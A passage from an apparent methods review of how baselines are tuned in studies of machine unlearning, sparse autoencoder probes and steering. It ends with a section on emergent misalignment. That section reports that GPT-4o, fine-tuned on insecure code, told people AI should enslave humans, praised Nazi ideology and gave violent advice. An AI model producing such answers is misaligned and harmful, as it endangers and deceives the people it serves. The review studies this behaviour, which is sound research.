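Chew and colleagues tried four to six configurations of each method. They tried four learning rates for eight of the nine methods, and for NPO, SCRUB and RMU they also tried three values of one other hyperparameter. The ninth method, MANU, has no learning rate, so they tried four amounts of pruning instead. They trained each configuration for eight epochs, took the best epoch in each of the four concept categories, and chose the configuration with the highest average score. They made these choices on the training examples and ranked the methods on the held-out ones.

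The table below gives the scores that follow from their published averages on LLaVA and on Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of similar size.

| Method | How it works | LLaVA score (rank) | Qwen score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| SCRUB | Pushes answers away from the original model's on the forget set and toward them on the retain set | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
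| IDK | Trains the model to decline forget-set questions | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL minimization | Gradient ascent plus a penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on the forget set | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | Removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | Gradient ascent plus training on unrelated answers | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
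| Gradient ascent | Trains the model to do worse on the forget set | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | Gradient ascent with a push that weakens | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |
| Original model | No unlearning | −3.8 | −1.5 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that simple methods win but that no method solves the task. They base the first conclusion on gradient difference and SCRUB being among the oldest of the nine methods. Gradient difference cut multiple-choice accuracy on retain-set photographs from 72.3% to 48.5% on LLaVA and from 86.7% to 56.7% on Qwen.

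The experiments used a single seed, so small gaps mean little. NPO came last on LLaVA by less than a tenth of a point, and IDK beat RMU on Qwen by about as much. Gradient difference's 26-point lead on LLaVA is much less likely to be due to chance.

MANU's inventors reported that it beat gradient difference on an earlier benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, which used one setting for all methods. On GEMMU, MANU came well behind gradient difference on both models. This reversal may not be due to tuning alone, because Chew and colleagues also changed the data. MLLMU-Bench uses invented people whom the model learns about through fine-tuning, while GEMMU uses knowledge from the model's original training.

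Chew and colleagues argue that this older knowledge is harder to remove. In a test with NPO, fine-tuned knowledge fell sharply within one epoch, while knowledge from the original training declined slowly. They used identical settings for both, so the settings could explain some of the gap. But a smaller gap also appeared when they averaged over eight methods.

They support the argument with a proof. Suppose that successful forgetting means lowering the model's knowledge of the target by $\gamma$, and that moving the weights by one unit of distance can change that knowledge by at most $K$. The weights then have to move by at least $\gamma/K$. Chew and colleagues assume that a move of length $d$ costs at least $\mu d^2/2$ in knowledge worth keeping, and that any gain it happens to bring is at most $\varepsilon_0 d$. The net loss is then at least

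$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is above zero as long as $\varepsilon_0$ is below $\mu\gamma/2K$. They acknowledge that the quadratic cost is a strong assumption. It comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it means that any sizeable move away from the original weights does harm.

They point out that restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes fine-tuned knowledge without any downside. This would not work on TOFU, because the model learned about the authors it should remember in the same fine-tuning.

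MANU's lower rank could therefore come from the tuning, the kind of knowledge or the held-out photographs. Rerunning MLLMU-Bench with tuned methods would help separate these effects, but Chew and colleagues do not report such a test.

### The search range and the score

The ranking on GEMMU also depends on which learning rates Chew and colleagues tried. On each model, six of the eight learning rates they chose were at the end of the range they had tried, so better ones may lie outside it. Results can change abruptly from one learning rate to the next. On the fruit questions on Qwen, three of the four rates tried for IDK left forget-set accuracy essentially unchanged after eight epochs, and only the highest worked.

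KL minimization's result on Qwen is the most doubtful. The method came third on LLaVA with a learning rate of 0.00005, but the highest rate tried on Qwen was 0.00002. Its forget average there fell only from 73.0 to 70.9, so it had hardly begun to unlearn, much as on LLaVA at 0.00001. RMU was tried on Qwen at rates up to 0.00005, and that was the rate chosen. Its lead of about 31 points over KL minimization on Qwen may therefore also be due to the settings. The rate chosen for gradient difference, the leading method, was also the highest tried on both models, so a wider search could improve its results too.

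Chew and colleagues also tuned one setting at a time. They chose a value for RMU's second setting, which controls how strongly it scrambles the activations, at a learning rate of 0.00001 and then used that value at 0.00005. Another value might work better at the higher rate.

The ranking also depends on the score, which puts RMU at a disadvantage by giving equal weight to questions with a photograph and questions in text. On Qwen, RMU cut multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set from 88.8% to 2.5% when the question came with a photograph, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when the text named the concept. For example, the model could still answer text questions about a landmark that it no longer recognised in a photograph.

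Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. It might satisfy someone who wants to stop a model from identifying strangers in photographs, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the model to lose private facts about them. If we average only the questions with photographs, RMU moves from fourth to second on Qwen, with 62.9 against 66.5 for SCRUB and 51.4 for gradient difference. On LLaVA, gradient difference stays first, but its lead over SCRUB shrinks from 30 points to half a point.

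The score also can't distinguish a model that has forgotten nothing from one that has forgotten everything, because both score close to zero. On Qwen, KL minimization ranks just above gradient ascent, although KL minimization changed almost nothing and gradient ascent roughly halved both averages. Someone choosing between the two methods would want to see those averages, which Chew and colleagues report in detail.

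NPO came last, and on both models it damaged the retain set about as much as the forget set. Chew and colleagues' description of NPO doesn't mention training on the retain set, but the version in Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning library includes it. If the GEMMU version doesn't, its rank doesn't indicate how well the OpenUnlearning version would do.

### Tuned baselines on image classifiers

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) had already run a much larger search on image classifiers. They compared 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and model. For each method and combination, they tried 300 settings, then ran the best one on ten models trained from different random starting weights. That makes 50,220 unlearned models, and they report over 100,000 for the whole study.

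They were partly interested in whether the usual baselines are any good. According to Cadet and colleagues, researchers compare most new methods of this kind with only three: gradient ascent, training on random labels for the forget set, and plain fine-tuning, which just continues ordinary training on the retain set. To judge accuracy, they divided each unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained reference's and measured how far the result was from 1. They added up these distances for the retain, forget and test sets:

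$$\text{deviation} = \left|\frac{R_U}{R_R}-1\right| + \left|\frac{F_U}{F_R}-1\right| + \left|\frac{T_U}{T_R}-1\right|$$

$R$, $F$ and $T$ are accuracies on the three sets. The subscript $U$ marks the unlearned model, and the subscript $R$ marks the retrained reference. A value of zero means the two models match perfectly on this measure.

They then sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups for each combination. On deviation, gradient ascent was never in the best group. It was in the worst group seven times and once failed to produce ten usable models. Their version of gradient difference was in the best group five times and the average group four times.

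Plain fine-tuning did better still, tying for first with eight of nine places in the best group. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a ResNet18 classifier ended with a deviation of 0.05 after fine-tuning and 1.61 after gradient ascent. A new method that beats only gradient ascent has therefore passed a very easy test. Fine-tuning is about as simple but is a much stronger baseline once tuned. Cadet and colleagues recommend replacing gradient ascent with gradient difference.

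These results are for forgetting a random 10% of the training images, so the ranking may not hold for language models that must forget particular facts.

Even with this much tuning, the ranking rule affects which method wins. Cadet and colleagues favour Masked Small Gradients, which tied with fine-tuning on deviation and was in the best group for resisting a basic privacy attack all nine times. They also counted how often each method offered a trade-off between deviation and privacy that no other method beat. Masked Small Gradients scored zero, level with gradient ascent, because it was reliably near the top but another method always offered a better trade-off. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet18, it reached 38% accuracy on the test images, against 55% for the retrained reference.

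Cadet and colleagues kept failures in the table. Fisher forgetting, which adds scaled noise to the weights, failed in all nine combinations, but readers cannot tell whether the method, the code or the search range caused the failures.

The largest reservation is that Cadet and colleagues chose the settings that brought each model closest to the retrained reference in accuracy and made the privacy attack least successful. The results therefore show how well each method can do with nearly ideal settings, and a user without the reference may do worse.

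### Choosing settings without the retrained reference

Dorna and colleagues tuned language models without using the reference. Their library, OpenUnlearning, lets a researcher write a method once and run it on three benchmarks: TOFU, the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, and MUSE, which tests the removal of news articles and books. The published paper lists 13 unlearning algorithms and 16 evaluations. Researchers had previously used different formulas for NPO on TOFU and MUSE. Dorna and colleagues also reworded TOFU's test questions, because the original benchmark reuses the training questions.

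Shared code removes many accidental differences between methods, but researchers still have to choose each method's settings. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 trials per method, and the grids they list contain 20 to 27 combinations. For gradient difference, they tried five learning rates and four weights on the retain term. NPO has three settings to tune, so they tried three values of each.

Giving every method the same small number of tuning trials favours methods with few settings. Suppose that a third of each setting's range works well, and that researchers try 27 random combinations. They will almost certainly find a good value for a method with one setting. For a method with three, only one combination in 27 is good on all of them, so the chance of finding at least one is $1-(26/27)^{27}$, or 64%. With 100 trials, it rises to 98%.

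Dorna and colleagues chose among the trials using the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, without the privacy score that their main ranking includes. This may help explain why gradient difference finished last in the main ranking and first in the one without privacy.

The retrained reference scored only 0.31 for forgetting, since a model can get parts of an answer right without having seen it. With its utility of 0.99, this gives a combined score of about 0.47. (Dorna and colleagues report 0.58, which also includes privacy.) Gradient difference had a combined score of 0.87. The tuning rule thus favoured settings that pushed a model's forgetting score far above the reference's, and the privacy score then penalised the model for that difference. A gentler version of gradient difference might have ranked higher, but this rule would have been unlikely to select it.

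Dorna and colleagues leave open whether researchers may tune on the same measures they later report. They see no harm in tuning on the forget set. Chew and colleagues accept this when the target is an exact string, such as a password or a card number, but object when it is a concept, because a model can fail to recognise five photographs of Tokyo Tower and still recognise the tower in others.

Holding back some photographs or rewording the questions deals with that objection, but tuning may also exploit a weakness in the measure. If researchers tune on word-for-word recall, they may choose a setting that makes the model rephrase its answers instead of forgetting them. Dorna and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for using only extraction strength to choose settings and judge results, and say their own procedure has similar limitations to a smaller degree.

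Reporting a measure that wasn't used in tuning would reveal this kind of failure. The drawback is that a method can then score poorly on something nobody tuned it to do, as gradient difference did. Reporting the two kinds of measure separately would help readers see whether a method failed at what it was tuned for or at something else.

The library's maintainers also publish results for TOFU and MUSE at default settings, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method. They say these figures are only for checking that the code works, and that careful tuning can considerably improve RMU and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO.

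SimNPO came first in Dorna and colleagues' main ranking, but it looks much worse in the default results. On the largest TOFU task, a statistical test compares each unlearned model with the retrained reference, and a p-value near 1 means the test finds no difference. SimNPO's p-values were below $10^{-190}$ in both sets of default results, while NPO's were 0.42 and 0.02. The main ranking uses other measures, so tuning may not account for the whole contrast. But a paper that copied the default results for its baselines could easily beat SimNPO without having a better method. Chew and colleagues suggest that shared settings are less of a problem for text than for images, but the maintainers' warning is about text.

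### How recent papers choose settings and checkpoints

Tuning rules vary among papers that propose new methods. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tried 100 settings each for their method and six baselines. Their method, Partial Model Collapse, has the model answer a forget-set question several times, picks an answer that differs from the model's original answer, and trains the model on it. After many rounds, the original answer becomes unlikely.

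| Study | Settings per method | How the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chew and colleagues | 4–6 | Largest gap between retain and forget averages on the training examples |
| Dorna and colleagues | 20–27 | Best combination of forgetting and utility |
| Scholten and colleagues | 100 | No single choice in the main comparison, which shows the best trade-offs |
| Cadet and colleagues | 300 | Smallest distance from the retrained reference, plus resistance to a privacy attack |

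Scholten and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by plotting utility against forgetting instead of naming one best setting. They ran five seeds on the two smaller of their three models and plotted the averages, which limits the effect of a lucky run. Their method offered clearly better trade-offs than the baselines on all three.

The equal number of settings is good evidence that they did not neglect the baselines, but it does not make the comparison equal in every way. They measure forgetting by how little the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, and their own method trains the model to reduce overlap with its original answer. After fine-tuning on TOFU, the original answer is often nearly the same as the correct one, so their method trains almost directly on the reported measure. A hundred settings for each method can also mean different amounts of computing, because their method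 has to generate new answers as it trains and kept improving after 20 epochs, while the baselines levelled off after ten.

On the largest (12-billion-parameter) model, they ran each experiment once and left out NPO and a related method, direct preference optimization. They explain that both need a second copy of the model as a reference, which makes them hard to scale. They disclose this reason, and it does not depend on the results, but it seems weak for NPO. The reference copy never changes, so they could have computed its probabilities for the 400 forget-set answers once and stored them. Without NPO, the winning method on the largest model beat a smaller group of baselines.

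Tuning on a substitute score that takes little compute, as in *Learning What to Forget*, allows a wider search, but a method that the score underrates may get the wrong settings.

Researchers must also decide which checkpoint to report. Chew and colleagues chose the best of eight epochs separately for people, landmarks, cars and fruits. Such a choice helps a method more if its results vary more between epochs. But the rule uses only the training examples, so a user could apply it to a new forget set. A user could not apply the rule in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, which picks the epoch closest to the retrained reference.

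*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning method that uses a checkpoint from before the model saw the forget set. The developer trains this checkpoint on the forget set, records how its weights change, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the final model's weights. How well this works depends on which checkpoint the developer has kept.

The paper reports results for all five checkpoints tried on OLMo-2-7B, an open language model. Its main test on TOFU measures how often a language model judge finds the unlearned model's answer closest to the retrained reference's. The best checkpoint scored 0.45 and NPO scored 0.30. The oldest checkpoint scored 0.31 and kept less knowledge of the other authors than NPO did (0.64 against 0.76). A developer who has saved only very early checkpoints would therefore have little reason to prefer the new method,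 which a table with only the best result would not have shown.

### The cost of tuning every baseline

Full tuning can take far more compute than running every method with the same settings. In Scholten and colleagues' study, testing seven methods with 100 settings each and five seeds per setting would take 3,500 runs per model. According to Dorna and colleagues, an experiment on their smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters, takes about 15 minutes. At that speed, 3,500 runs would take one graphics processor about 36 days, and larger models take much longer. If reviewers demanded such a search from everyone, small research groups could struggle to publish at all, and others might test fewer models or baselines to free up the compute.

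But a fair comparison does not need a search of that size. The main concern is that researchers tune their own method for months and the baselines hardly at all. They can correct this by giving every method the same modest amount of tuning. Trying four learning rates was enough to move KL minimization on LLaVA from seemingly useless to third place. When the best value is at the end of the range, one or two more runs will show whether the range was too narrow.

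Researchers could also tune on a small model and reuse the settings on a large one, but this is risky. Chew and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for LLMU on both of their models and chose 0.00005 for LLaVA and 0.00002 for Qwen, even though the models are similar in size. A short search around the reused value would be safer than using it unchanged.

Tuning baselines also takes less work if researchers share their models and code. Dorna and colleagues have released more than 450 model checkpoints, including the unlearned models from their comparison, and Cadet and colleagues have published their code. A group with a new method can start from these settings and put its own effort into checking them. This works best when the new test uses the same model and data, since a baseline tuned for TOFU may be badly tuned for photographs of landmarks.

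## Sparse autoencoder probes: a simpler baseline that was left out

Tuning helps only the baselines that researchers include. Sparse autoencoder probes, which read concepts from a model's activations, looked promising partly because the baseline they were compared with could use only the last token of each text. The same researchers who first reported good results for the probes later showed this.

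### Probes on activations and probes on features

As a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations, for example to detect whether a prompt asks for help with a weapon. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one token, $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is yes, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, $x$ has about 3,500 entries, each with its own weight.

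A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses $x$ as a much longer list $z$ of features, few of them active at once. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective, which in the present notation is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - c - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

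The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations from the features, using a constant $c$ and a matrix $D$ with one direction per feature. The second term penalises using many features at once. Training does not specify which concepts to find, but many features match something a person can recognise, such as basketball or ungrammatical sentences. A feature probe is a classifier trained on $z$ instead of $x$.

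Feature probes should help when data are poor. With 20 labelled sentences and 3,500 weights, many probes fit the training data perfectly, and most of them are wrong about new sentences. If one feature already tracks grammar, a grammar probe needs only a few weights. Mislabelled sentences should also do less damage, because the probe has few other features it can use to fit the errors. But the autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, so some information is lost. With plenty of clean data, the ordinary probe should do at least as well.

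In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on sparse autoencoder features and on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). For the feature probes, they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt (max-pooling). These probes did slightly better than the raw-activation probes on synthetic test prompts, and slightly worse on a set of human prompts.

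The features had a clearer lead on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

Bricken and colleagues asked readers to treat these results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting, and called raw activations a strong baseline. They max-pooled both the features and the raw activations, but using the same pooling for both probes can favor one of them, just as a shared learning rate can. A feature's maximum shows whether its concept came up anywhere in the prompt, while the maximum of a single raw activation shows very little, because one concept usually involves many activations at once. Bricken and colleagues suggested that learned pooling might improve both probes, but did not test it.

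### A toolkit with and without the new method

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions for probes to answer, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a tweet is happy. They used Gemma-2-9B with publicly available autoencoders, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

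They tested five baseline methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They tried ten settings for each method. For the feature probes, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

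They then used a test they call the "quiver of arrows" to check whether feature probes add anything to the five baselines. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added the feature probes to the set, picked again by validation AUC, and measured the feature probes' contribution as the change in test AUC.

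This difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while a feature probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone who cannot see the test data would switch to the feature probe because of its higher validation score, and their test score would drop from 0.89 to 0.87. If the researchers had counted whichever method did best on the test data, adding a method, even a useless one, could never have lowered the score.

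Under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, a feature probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding feature probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they also tried four conditions where the features seemed more likely to help.

| Condition | What they changed | What they compared | Result for feature probes |
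|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without feature probes | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Toolkit with and without feature probes | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One feature probe and logistic regression | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations | One feature probe and logistic regression | Often worse |

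They dropped the toolkit test in the last two conditions because it needs validation data that resemble the test data. When labels are wrong, the validation labels are wrong too.

The result for translated prompts is the opposite of what Bricken and colleagues found. One feature identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after translation into French because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The published Gemma autoencoders were trained mostly on English text, so the two results may reflect each autoencoder's training data more than feature probes in general.

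Kantamneni and colleagues made two design choices that favoured the baselines. They read the activations at layer 20, where the baselines did best, and they offered several feature probes at once, which gave these probes more chances to score well on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. Two other choices favoured the feature probes. The team used test scores to decide which autoencoders to include, which they disclose as a slight leak, and they chose the feature probe when methods tied on validation data. Ties happened often with very few examples, so the number of times a feature probe was picked is a poor guide to its quality. These details probably don't explain the overall result, which also held in a direct comparison of test scores and, except on the shifted data, on Llama.

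### Letting the baseline read the whole text

All of these probes used only the last token, as most probing studies do. Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know why they had not reproduced the advantage that Bricken and colleagues reported. The single dataset in the earlier study might have happened to suit sparse autoencoder features, or the difference might have come from pooling across tokens. They tested the effect of pooling with three comparisons on a random sample of datasets.

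| What the feature probes could use | What the baselines could use | Datasets on which feature probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Pooled or last token, chosen by validation score | Pooled or last token, chosen by validation score | 8.7% |

In the second comparison, the feature probes differ from the baselines both in using features and in pooling over the whole text. A paper that reported only this comparison would have credited the features with a gain that came largely from pooling.

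Max-pooling works badly on raw activations, so a fair third comparison needed a different kind of pooled baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The learned vector $v$ measures how strongly each token suggests a positive answer, as the weights do in an ordinary probe. The learned vector $q$ sets how much each token counts, and the shares $a_t$ add up to 1. If one token in a long prompt reveals the answer, its share can be close to 1. This baseline is still simple, with only twice as many weights as a last-token probe.

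Once the baselines could pool, the feature probes lost 10.9 of the 17.4 percentage points they had gained. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 datasets, but none of the three percentages behind these figures is a whole number of datasets out of 60. They match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46, so some datasets may be missing from the count. If so, the reversal depends on only five datasets.

The feature probes also have somewhat more wins in the last comparison than they had at the start. That comparison may not be completely fair, because the baseline learned how to pool while the feature probes used a fixed rule. A feature probe with learned pooling might do better, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested.

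### How the researchers changed their minds

Kantamneni and Engels had reached a much more positive conclusion in an earlier post about the project, based on just over 60 datasets. Across datasets and training sizes, feature probes beat the best of the five baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels wrong, feature probes beat logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets. Kantamneni and Engels called them a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but later added a note at the top of the post withdrawing this conclusion.

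*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that the wins on noisy data came from looking at test scores. Validation scores did not reliably show which of the two probes would do better, and the paper concludes that the wins were probably chance. A method that wins on 40% of datasets is of little use if nobody can identify those datasets beforehand.

Another early success was finding flaws in datasets. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the most useful feature responded to punctuation, which helped tell the two apart because the ChatGPT texts ended with a full stop more often. Kantamneni and Engels thought that only features could reveal such a shortcut. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested running the ordinary probe over a large body of unrelated text to see which tokens it responded to most. Those tokens were also mostly punctuation marks.

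The features still had a practical advantage because existing tools made the search much easier. The two researchers also think their baseline could miss a shortcut that was only the second or third most important pattern in a dataset.

A similar case is more ambiguous. One feature seemed to recognise ungrammatical sentences that CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, labels as grammatical. Logistic regression also found such sentences. When three language models voted on the correct labels for 1,000 sentences, the single feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label. But all the classifiers were about equally accurate on the corrected labels overall, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

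Kantamneni and Engels write that the reversals were discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win", so they probably did not neglect the features on purpose. Their approach was still asymmetric, because they looked for a better baseline whenever the features were ahead. Someone who kept improving the feature probes whenever the baselines were ahead might have stopped at a different result. They acknowledge that more work on feature probes could change the outcome. They tried eight autoencoder designs from the previous two years and found no statistically significant improvement with newer ones.

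### A positive result with a weaker baseline

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Gallifant and colleagues summed each feature's values over all tokens, then set the result to 1 if it passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. In most tasks, classifiers trained on these values beat both probes on raw activations and classifiers based on word counts. But the probes on raw activations used only the last token, so the comparison resembles the one in which Kantamneni and colleagues saw SAE probes win 19.6% of the time.

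Kantamneni and colleagues tried the threshold and found that it made feature probes worse, but their method differed from that of Gallifant and colleagues. They applied the threshold to each feature's maximum across tokens, while Gallifant and colleagues applied it to the sum, which a feature can pass by being weakly active on many tokens. Gallifant and colleagues also gave their classifier every feature, not just the top 128.

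Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that the two studies need not contradict each other, because they differ in pooling, choice of features, classifier and baseline. They also warn against blaming pooling alone, since both studies tried it. This seems right. The reversal shows that the baseline mattered within one study, but not how Gallifant and colleagues' classifiers would have done against a baseline with learned pooling. To find out, researchers would have to keep the model, layer, data and tuning budget the same and change one element at a time. In October 2026, the survey still listed such a comparison as future work.

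In a less closely matched comparison, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that feature probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. They note that their test slightly favoured the linear probes, because they had used features to find and remove misleading patterns in the data. Two of them, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the 113-dataset study, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

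Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects in *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* that recent tests mostly used clean labels and test data close to the training data, so they may understate the value of features in practice. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. Kantamneni and colleagues did test wrong labels and shifted data, but their eight shifted datasets are weak evidence about real deployments.

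### Prompts as a baseline for steering

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders for steering, which means changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening features while it writes. The obvious simple alternative is to ask for the desired output in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with prompting and other simple baselines, and reported in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

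A later benchmark gives an idea of how much the choice of baselines matters. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report average scores over 32 languages on a scale of 0 to 100. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer was in the right language and how relevant it was.

| Method | Score |
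|---|---|
| Adding a direction calculated from raw activations | 84.5 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Adding a direction taken from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Adding a direction calculated from autoencoder features | 42.3 |

The first and last methods work in nearly the same way. Both take the difference between the average values for the target language and for other text, and add a multiple of it while the model writes. They differ in whether the averages come from raw activations or from autoencoder features. Steering with the raw direction easily outperformed both prompting and the autoencoder. If the benchmark had left out the raw direction, prompting would have looked like the best option.

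Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two steering methods used different layers and that autoencoders existed for only five layers, so the 42-point gap may not be due to the features alone. But one of those five was layer 20, where the raw direction worked best, so a missing autoencoder at that layer cannot explain the gap.

Prompting is a fair baseline in these tests because anyone who can change a model's activations can also prompt the model. Prompting would be less relevant if the aim were to learn how the model represents language, since prompting it wouldn't show this.

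### Prompts and filters as a baseline for unlearning

In unlearning, a prompt is harder to judge as a fair baseline. Thaker and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning to prompts and filters. A prompt can instruct the model to act as if it knew nothing about a topic. A filter checks the question or the answer and blocks it if it touches on the topic. Both are easy to set up and leave the model's knowledge intact.

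On many benchmarks, a filter would score about as well as a method that alters the weights. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, unlearning lowers accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. A filter could match this by catching nine out of ten of these questions and replacing the model's answer with a random choice, which is right 25% of the time. The expected accuracy would be $0.9 \times 25 + 0.1 \times 65.5$, or about 29%. If the filter rarely blocked harmless questions, utility would hardly change.

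Whether the filter is a fair competitor depends on who runs the model and what the unlearning is for. If a company offers a model only through its own website, users cannot remove the company's prompt or filter. When the goal is to keep hazardous information from those users, an unlearning method should have to beat a good filter, including against users who try to get around it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the filter offers no protection. If someone has asked for their personal data to be erased, blocking questions about them does not erase the data, even if the filter scores well.

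A prompt or filter is worth testing even if it would be an unacceptable solution, because the result shows what the benchmark measures. If a model told to feign ignorance gets a top score, the benchmark cannot distinguish lost knowledge from withheld knowledge. An unlearning method's high score on the same benchmark is then weak evidence that the method removed any knowledge.

In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues use a model's unsupported statements to find neurons that may store unwanted memories, and then weaken those neurons. They name four baselines that leave the weights fixed, including in-context unlearning and a prompt that tells the model to pretend to forget. They explain in an appendix that, when comparing computing requirements, they report these baselines as "inference-time controls", separately from methods that edit the model.

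The separation makes sense for comparing compute, since editing a model takes a lot of compute once, while a long prompt adds a little to every question. But none of the results tables includes the four baselines' scores on forgetting or utility, so readers cannot tell whether the new method works better than a prompt.

Fixed weights are also an awkward dividing line for this paper, because its own method keeps the original weights frozen. It trains a gate $\gamma_i$ between 0 and 1 for about 1% of the neurons in each layer and multiplies each of those neurons' activations by $1-\gamma_i$. Unlike a prompt, though, the gates can become part of the weights. The next step in the network multiplies the activations $a$ by a matrix $W$, and

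$$W\big((1-\gamma)\odot a\big) = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(1-\gamma)\big)\,a$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A developer could therefore shrink the corresponding columns of $W$ once and publish the result as an ordinary model with no gates to remove.

The same cannot be done with ULD, the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, which subtracts a small assistant model's output from the original model's. Anyone who has the original model can leave out the assistant. Yet the main TOFU table includes ULD, with an average score of 0.634 against 0.722 for the new method when the model has to forget 5% of the authors. DExperts, one of the four baselines without scores, also relies on helper models during text generation.

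A single table of every method, stating who could undo each one, would be more useful. The attacks Zhang, Zhong and colleagues already run could show how much this matters. Their extraction prompts recovered 38.4% of the forgotten material from their own model and 53.6% from one treated with a version of NPO. A good filter might do better than either. In their relearning test, which retrained the models on up to 50 examples, restoring 90% of the original behaviour took 820 steps for their model and 290 for the NPO model. An attacker who has the weights could remove a filter without any retraining.

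## Emergent misalignment: leaving out incoherent answers and choosing questions

Studies of emergent misalignment usually discard a model's incoherent answers before calculating how often it gives harmful ones. Many also reuse eight questions that the first researchers picked after seeing how the model answered them. Both choices affect the percentages that later papers compare.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

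Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in a preprint in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security flaw and no warning about it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected. But it also told people that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. The paper calls this emergent misalignment.

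Betley and colleagues trained three kinds of control model: one on secure code, one on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it (for example, for teaching), and one on complying with harmful requests. None behaved like the original insecure-code model, so they suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

On the paper's "selected questions", the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

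### How two scores become a percentage

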